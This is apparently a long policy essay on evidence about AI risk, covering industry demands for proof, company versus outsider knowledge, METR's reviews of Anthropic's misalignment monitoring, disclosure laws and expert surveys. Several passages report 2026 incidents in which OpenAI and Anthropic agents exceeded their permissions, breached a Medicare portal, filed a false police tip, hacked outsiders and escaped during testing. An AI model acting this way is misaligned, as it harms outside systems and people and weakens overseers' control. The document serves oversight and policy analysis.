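Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have demanded proof to delay action before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his words beside a 2024 letter on AI regulation and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign of delay and later broke with the company. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

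The comparison with the tobacco industry's demands for more evidence has limits. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing a harm that doctors could count, whereas nobody can count deaths from loss of control over AI. Some AI executives have also warned that their product might kill everyone, which tobacco executives did not do. The tobacco history still shows the danger of asking for more evidence without saying how much would be enough. Casper and colleagues criticize the 2024 appeal for this, because its milestones, such as a classification of risks and research on marginal risk, are too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers have reached them.

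They also found that five of the seventeen authors had business ties that the appeal did not disclose. The five were Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, who included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were. The version in Science names company roles for several authors, including three of the five.

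The omission was a real failing because the document was written for policymakers, who might have read it differently had they known. But the omission does not make the appeal wrong, and the document also called for incident reporting and a registry, so it did not simply list what industry wanted. The two groups have since moved closer. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions, and he said in his 2025 interview that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

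So the conclusion does not hold for rules that mainly produce information, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It still counts somewhat against licences, bans and pauses. Whether those are justified depends on how much harm waiting would do, and according to the first premise, nobody can estimate that.

### Who uses the argument

Investors have mostly used this argument against laws on catastrophic risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that governments should not go beyond existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risk. He thought the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom called for "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed it.

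Opponents of AI rules make the same demand for evidence even when the harms are much better documented. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem". By then, Amazon had already abandoned its recruiting tool because it discriminated. If documented cases don't meet the demand, it is unclear what evidence would.

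*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and that governments should not make it a global priority. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and his three co-authors are Montreal academics. The paper also lists developments that would make the threat more credible, which gives both sides something to watch for. One is the full automation of mines, power plants and chip factories, without which an AI would still need people to keep it running. Another is governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

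Social scientists have also used this argument against AI companies' warnings. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers calculated probabilities or dates, but almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that such an AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues think that the calculations make the papers seem more precise than they are, and that powerful companies promote talk of uncontrollable AI to raise their value. Their search ended in September 2024 and covered only papers in two academic databases, so it left out the companies' test reports. The review is good evidence that the journal literature was speculative, but weaker evidence that no better risk assessments existed elsewhere.

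In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that warnings of coming superintelligence encourage the public to trust AI systems too much and hide the choices that companies make in building them. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who looks for where these systems break, finds them fragile. He wants policy to begin with the most likely harms, such as biased automated decisions. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reads Narayanan and Kapoor similarly and finds nothing in their argument that counts against laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. Investors who hope for fewer rules and social scientists who hope for different ones can therefore agree that the estimates are speculative.

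### Two warnings that events have tested

In 2023, Richards and colleagues classed rogue AI as a hypothetical risk rather than an existing one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents exceeded their permissions. This confirmed the warning that capable systems would exceed their limits in real use, but not the further warning that people would be unable to stop them.

Amodei's warning of a "white-collar bloodbath" has less support so far. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety but found little sign of mass job losses by the spring of 2026. American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Amodei had allowed up to five years, so he could still be right, and national averages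 may hide losses among particular groups, such as the young. But anyone can check his forecast against monthly government statistics, whereas the public has had to rely largely on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic to learn what the agents did.

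## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

Most of the records of what the agents did in 2026 are on company servers, where outsiders can't read them. These records are part of a company's operational knowledge, which it gains by building, testing and running AI systems. A frontier AI company also knows about models it has not released, how much computing power it used for training, how its own staff use AI, what customers do with its products and how well its safeguards work. By late 2026 outsiders had some information about each of these, usually because a company had chosen to disclose it.

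### What outsiders could see in late 2026

Unreleased models are hard to study because outsiders may not know they exist. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's record in November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, pointed out that Anthropic's charts end with three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released. The public can now see roughly how capable these models are but still can't test how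 they behave.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification that the total includes the later stages of training. backslashN found the figure alarming because many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors might monitor the wrong ones. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have exceeded it.

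Even so, people had been designing these agreements around estimates that Anthropic's staff knew were too high. The company has a reason for its silence, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information. But the public can't check Kaplan's figure any better than it could check the old estimates.

Companies also know, though not precisely, how much of their research is now done by AI. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic based its estimate mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found this support inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. For the next report, in August, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. METR's *Review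 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People without such access have only scattered figures, such as the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, which a critic of the company cited in October.

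It is even harder for outsiders to see what customers ask for, partly because companies have to protect their customers' privacy. This matters for biological weapons, where the published tests are out of date. In a reply to that critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biology. He also said the company had blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. If he is right, the risk is greater than the public evidence suggests. But the public sees only the cases that Anthropic selects, and can't tell how many harmless requests its filters block by mistake.

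*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues), published in December 2025, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall came from new questions and newly included companies, so not every developer necessarily became more secretive. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models.

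Companies also publish less about safety than about capabilities. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that frontier labs consistently report their scores on capability tests but not on most safety tests, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. Outside evaluators have compared the public and private evidence for one safeguard, the monitoring of AI inside Anthropic.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

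Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a 186-page assessment of its models, published with some passages removed. A long appendix describes how the company monitors internal use, partly with automated checks that run afterwards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

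Jurkovic and her colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all 186 pages could therefore have formed too favourable a view. Jurkovic and her colleagues described their own review as "relatively lightweight", and they could not establish how well the monitoring worked in practice because they had no evidence beyond the internal report.

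Sometimes AI companies are also unaware of problems with their own safeguards. A cybersecurity writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters that Anthropic relies on to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. It disclosed the gap in its August report and revised its past risk assessment as a result.

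### Incidents that came to light months later

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

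In a similar case in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026).

A company may report an incident late because it was slow to notice it or because it noticed and did not tell anyone. The police complained of both. The dates alone do not show how much of the three months OpenAI spent unaware of the Medicare breach. The difference matters for policy because a legal deadline for reporting usually starts when the company discovers an incident. Such a deadline does little about slow detection, and a company that monitors its agents poorly may have less to report.

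### Should those who know most define the risks?

What AI companies know that outsiders don't gives some support to the view that they should say what the risks of AI are. The argument is good for questions about what a company's own systems did or can do. Outsiders could not have corrected the compute estimates with any confidence, and they can't count the weapons requests that Anthropic blocked. Even on these questions, a company's account may be poor, because a survey of 16 employees is thin evidence and a filter can fail for eleven months without anyone noticing. But outsiders who ignore what companies know about their own systems will usually make worse mistakes.

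The argument is much weaker for effects on people elsewhere. OpenAI was well placed to reconstruct what its agent did in the Medicare portal, but the agency was better placed to judge what the breach meant for patients. A lab that makes a hiring program does not see who stays unemployed because of it. The *Risk Report* covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but leaves out lost jobs and misleading answers. That is a reasonable scope for a report on catastrophes, but lawmakers who took it as a list of what AI puts at risk would miss most of the harms that people outside the company know best. A company can shape the conclusions of a risk assessment before it tests anything because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the planning stage determines which impacts get attention, which groups have a say, and how much risk counts as acceptable.

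How much risk is acceptable is a value judgment, not a technical question. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the breach itself "completely unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of its own agents' unintended actions as minimal, and the Philadelphia police still objected. Everyone involved could have been right about the facts. The company knew more about the software, but that gave it no special authority over what a police force or a government should tolerate.

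Anthropic also sets the thresholds for its own models. Between its February and August reports, it changed the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since early ones are often vague. But Anthropic, which sells the models, made these changes without the people who would bear the risk.

That conflict of interest matters even for questions of fact, because the same log can support more than one explanation. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its systems rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration explanation makes the problem look like an ordinary engineering error,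 which is easier to fix and less likely to delay a product. It could have been partly true, but members of Congress could not check it independently.

When an AI company discloses something that hurts it, the disclosure deserves more trust than the company's reassurances. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing much that it did not have to, including a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Such an admission doesn't prove that nothing worse remains hidden, because it may also win the company a reputation for candour.

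### Access for outside evaluators

The obvious remedy is to let outsiders see the private evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. Early in 2026, METR ran a wider pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could leave the study without METR announcing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims. These terms make a published report look more complete than it is, because readers can't tell how many companies withdrew, if any.

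In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools on roughly the same terms as its own risk staff. It gave up the right to veto what they publish, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can still remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. In the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole text and to redact parts of it, but used neither.

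Anthropic compares the new arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) had already rejected this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, when Amodei first promised such access. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

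The last objection is the most serious, since a bank can't send a government inspector home. The social ties matter too, but METR published an unfavourable judgement while Anthropic still held a veto, which is some evidence of independence. Access alone also isn't enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

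Outside evaluators who publish only a verdict become insiders too, because everyone else has to trust them instead of the company. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, for three reasons. Rival companies rarely share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Outside scientists could join the discussion of standards, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees do from going faster. The public could also tell whether an evaluator is rigorous or just friendly to the company.

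She admits there are limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Some evidence, such as a precise account of which requests get past a filter, would also help attackers. But that doesn't justify keeping every embarrassing fact secret, and a company can less easily use security as an excuse when an evaluator can publicly object to a redaction.

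Independent testers need less from a company because they can study released products without inside access, but they do need protection from it. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may break its terms of use, lose the account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who do such work in good faith. This protection would produce more evidence on biased answers and weak filters, which outsiders can test, but not on unreleased models or internal monitoring.

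### Duties to disclose

Companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they want. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosure, although companies and their critics both influenced what the two American laws cover. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the two state laws.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
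|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |

Both state laws require the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set levels of danger. SB 53 also requires them to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

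SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only source for something a company has decided to hide. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents and who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on more general employment law. Employees also can't report a problem that nobody at the company has noticed, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters.

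The reporting duties would probably have missed the incidents of 2026. Under SB 53, an incident is critical if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A portal breach with minor effects or a tip marked as spam probably wouldn't qualify. Even a qualifying report would go to California's emergency office, so it would be of little immediate use to an Australian health agency. A duty to notify whoever owns the affected system would address the late warnings more directly.

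Kaplan's figures suggest that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, but a company with efficient methods that didn't want to publish them might have no legal duty to do so. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, so its rule covers more models. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, compute was a reasonable guide to capability when the EU drafted its law, but has become a weaker one as developers gain more from other techniques.

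Companies also write the frameworks they must publish, and a firm that is held accountable for breaking its promises has some reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, complained that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be true when the science changes every few months, but it leaves the public with less to enforce on internal use, the area it can see least.

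European law may have the same gap. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the testing during which agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The European Commission may soon have to take a position on this. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

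## What surveys of AI experts show, and how the questions shape the answers

Lawmakers who can't inspect a company's systems can still ask AI researchers what they fear. Two large surveys asked researchers different questions and got results that seem at first to conflict. In mid-2024, a team at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

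Each side of the dispute over AI risk can therefore cite a survey figure. O'Donovan and colleagues present theirs as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to speculative risks. Grace and colleagues think theirs shows that most AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe.

The London team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take the survey. The invitations were in English and offered no payment. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses represent 4.3% of the people invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

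Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered each person $50 to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher, so both samples include few company staff.

### One worry or one probability

The two results are compatible because a person's greatest worry need not be extinction for that person to think extinction possible. Suppose 1,000 researchers answer both questions as follows (the numbers are invented):

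| Researchers | Greatest worry | Chance they give to extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Extinction | 50% |
| 566 | Misinformation, lost jobs or another harm | 5% |
| 400 | Misinformation, lost jobs or another harm | 1% |

Here 3.4% name extinction, and the median probability given to it is 5%. The 566 researchers in the middle are being consistent. They might name fake videos because they are almost sure these will disrupt elections, while giving extinction a 5% chance.

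In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked roughly half the sample how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The example fits the mean less well. Its mean is about 5%, but the real survey's was 16.2%, and at least a quarter of the respondents gave 19% or more. It is harder to explain why someone who believed in a one-in-five chance of extinction would name hype or privacy as their greatest worry. Some may have been thinking of disempowerment, or of a disaster centuries away, since the basic question set no time limit. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that nobody can tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Other respondents may have given a number they had hardly thought about.

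### What a change of wording does

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

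Respondents asked about extinction from loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI in general, as in the 2022 survey. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

A related study found a far larger effect. College graduates who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, gave probabilities of AI extinction nearly a million times lower than others did. That would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that a researcher with a tiny number in mind would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair defense of the median, but it doesn't make 5% a reliable forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such probabilities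 still applies. AI Impacts also suggests a more modest use for the survey, which is to refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

The question format also affected the London respondents' answers. When they chose negative effects of AI from a list, 77% picked misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). Only 8.8% mentioned it when they had to write down one worry. So the 8.8% doesn't measure how many researchers think misinformation is a problem, and the 3.4% likewise doesn't measure how many take existential risk seriously.

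The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

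### How the London team sorted the answers

The 3.4% figure also depends on how the London team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

Besides "existential risk", four categories covered related fears: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The five shares add up to 12.0%, more than the largest single category, malicious use (10.6%). The combined share must be lower if some answers fell into more than one of the five, but the overlap may be small. When O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about how people use AI, whose shares add up to 26.8%, they found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one.

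Not all of the 12% concerns existential risk. One answer under "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which doesn't really express a worry. Another, under "alignment and control", was about important decisions made with AI that might not share human interests, which could describe a bank's use of AI as easily as a catastrophe. However, a researcher who feared an AI-designed plague would probably have been counted under malicious use, and so left out of the 12%.

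O'Donovan and colleagues had reasons for separating these fears, but they grouped the worries about use, which makes loss of control look rarer by comparison. Loss of control would be among the more common concerns if it were grouped more broadly, but at least 88% of the answers would still have been about something else.

### A lower threshold for catastrophe

A survey led from MIT produced much more alarming numbers, partly because its questions covered smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds on 24 kinds of risk. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if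 nobody took further precautions. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%.

"Catastrophe" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold was $10 billion until a trial run showed that some risks already cost more than that every year. Humanity would survive a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments also had different participants, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

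Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the result for the 18 risks as a forecast that some catastrophe is almost certain, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably linked. For example, one cyberattack could count under several headings. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely.

The ranking in this study also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came twentieth for severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The two questions differed in more than wording, because experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, while everyone could choose their top three from all 24 risks.

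That rule brought in relevant knowledge, but it may also have raised the estimates, because people often specialise in a danger that already troubles them. Some risks had as few as 34 raters. Experts could nominate themselves, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The participants were also a different kind of expert from people who publish AI papers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, mentions risk managers from financial firms, government policymakers and staff of AI safety institutes. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis.

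### Experts and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the public disagreed mainly about AI's benefits, rather than its dangers as they had expected. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. Given the same list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public from only one, so small differences between the groups mean little.

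O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared their answers with those from a survey of the public. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. Only about 8% of the invited scientists replied, so these shares may not hold for the whole profession. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that familiarity with AI removes the fear of it, since many scientists seem to expect both great benefits and high risks.

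### The certainty trough

This mixture of hope and worry might suggest that people who know AI well are less sure about it than those who talk about it most. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a general version of this idea, the "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from a technology. He argued that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are uncertain because they know how their tests can go wrong. People one step away, such as managers who rely on the results, see fewer of these problems and are more confident. Those furthest away, or opposed to the technology, are also doubtful.

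If MacKenzie's claim holds for AI, it is a reason to distrust investors and officials who are confident about the danger, whether they call it imaginary or imminent. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the claim, because they find more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology.

The London team's survey doesn't really test this, because they asked people what worried them, not how sure they were. Researchers can disagree with one another while each is completely confident. A proper test would also need a group one step away from the research, such as investors or company executives, but the team compared researchers with the British public, who are much further away. On one question about training data, 25% of the public answered "don't know", against 5% of the researchers. That fits the far side of MacKenzie's graph but doesn't test the dip. The team did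 ask how much each respondent's job involved AI, but they didn't include this among the five factors they tested for links with people's worries.

Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring personal uncertainty. In their survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes. But they also didn't survey a group one step away from the research.

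It is also unclear which experts are closest to the subject. A university researcher may know a great deal about AI but have no direct access to the unreleased models inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Technical skill doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to think about it.

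### Company and university researchers

Company and university researchers give similar answers about existential risk from AI. Karanam reports that about 3% of each group named it as their greatest worry, and Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave it a median probability of 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that working for a company makes researchers dismiss or exaggerate the risk of extinction.

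The London team did find differences on other subjects:

- Hype was the main worry of 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers.
- Jobs worried 9% of company researchers and 7% of university researchers.
- The environment worried about 2% of university researchers and almost nobody in companies.
- Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

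With about fifty categories and the usual 5% significance threshold, two or three differences would appear by chance. The results for hype and the environment are far too strong to be chance, but the small gap on jobs could be. The hype result is also the opposite of what one would expect if researchers simply repeated their employers' marketing.

Researchers' main concerns varied more with their beliefs about the future of AI than with their employers. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1% and 10%. A company might still influence its staff's concerns indirectly, by hiring people who share its view of AI's future or by persuading employees to adopt it. Neither survey followed people over time, so neither can show whether this happens.

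Neither survey reports separate results for frontier AI companies, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Their "industry" category includes firms of every kind. The respondents were also researchers, not the executives and policy staff who speak to governments. A company's engineers could have the same worries as university scientists while its lobbyists told legislators something else. Both surveys also took place before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents of 2026, which may have changed minds in either group.

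A majority of the researchers in the London sample agreed that the technology industry "plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". People tend to agree with survey statements, and most of these respondents worked at universities, so the majority might have been smaller with neutral wording or more company staff. Their answers also can't show how much influence companies actually have, but they do come from people who see which projects get money and computing power.

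## How company funding, computing power and hiring affect research questions

A company can change what a field believes, even if every scientist in it is honest, by deciding which questions get money, who can use the best models and which results to publish. The researchers who told the London team that industry has too big a role in setting priorities were not accusing anyone of faking data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes how such influence works in technology research, mostly with examples from social media.

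Some studies of industry influence show only that companies write or pay for many of the papers. Others show that companies affect which topics people study. The most serious charge, that companies affect what researchers conclude, is also the hardest to prove.

### How companies can shift a field

The simplest way for companies to influence research questions is to fund some and not others. Coca-Cola has funded research on how inactivity causes obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos do cause disease, so the studies could be sound and still draw attention away from sugar and cigarettes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in research on online misinformation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false stories, which emphasises users' behaviour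 rather than how the platforms choose what to show them.

In AI, companies also control the equipment. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had participated more since 2012, when deep learning, the method behind today's AI, began its rise. Most other researchers now build on what companies release. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, with companies having made nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues say that this reliance does not prove corporate capture, since it is very hard to distinguish from useful collaboration.

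Relying on company models still limits the questions researchers can study. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. A researcher with API access can count a model's bad answers but usually can't look inside the model to see what produced them.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced careers through AI papers published from 2000 to 2020 and found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to companies. Deep learning researchers and those with many citations were more likely to leave. Those who left were at first more influential than similar colleagues who stayed, but this advantage shrank the longer they worked in industry. Some of their later work may therefore have gone unpublished.

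An employer can also object to what its researchers write. By the same account, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute with management over a paper on the risks of large language models. Her case became public, but outsiders would not know if a colleague responded to it by quietly dropping a project that management might dislike.

Some researchers keep a university post while they work for a company, as LeCun did at Meta. This can give academics and their students computing power they could not otherwise afford, but it also gives them a reason to choose projects the company will support. Dual appointments also complicate research statistics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) assigned each author to a single institution, so a professor with two employers counted for only one of them.

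Companies can run many internal studies and publish the ones they like. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a failed measure, and outsiders could not tell how many measures the company had tried.

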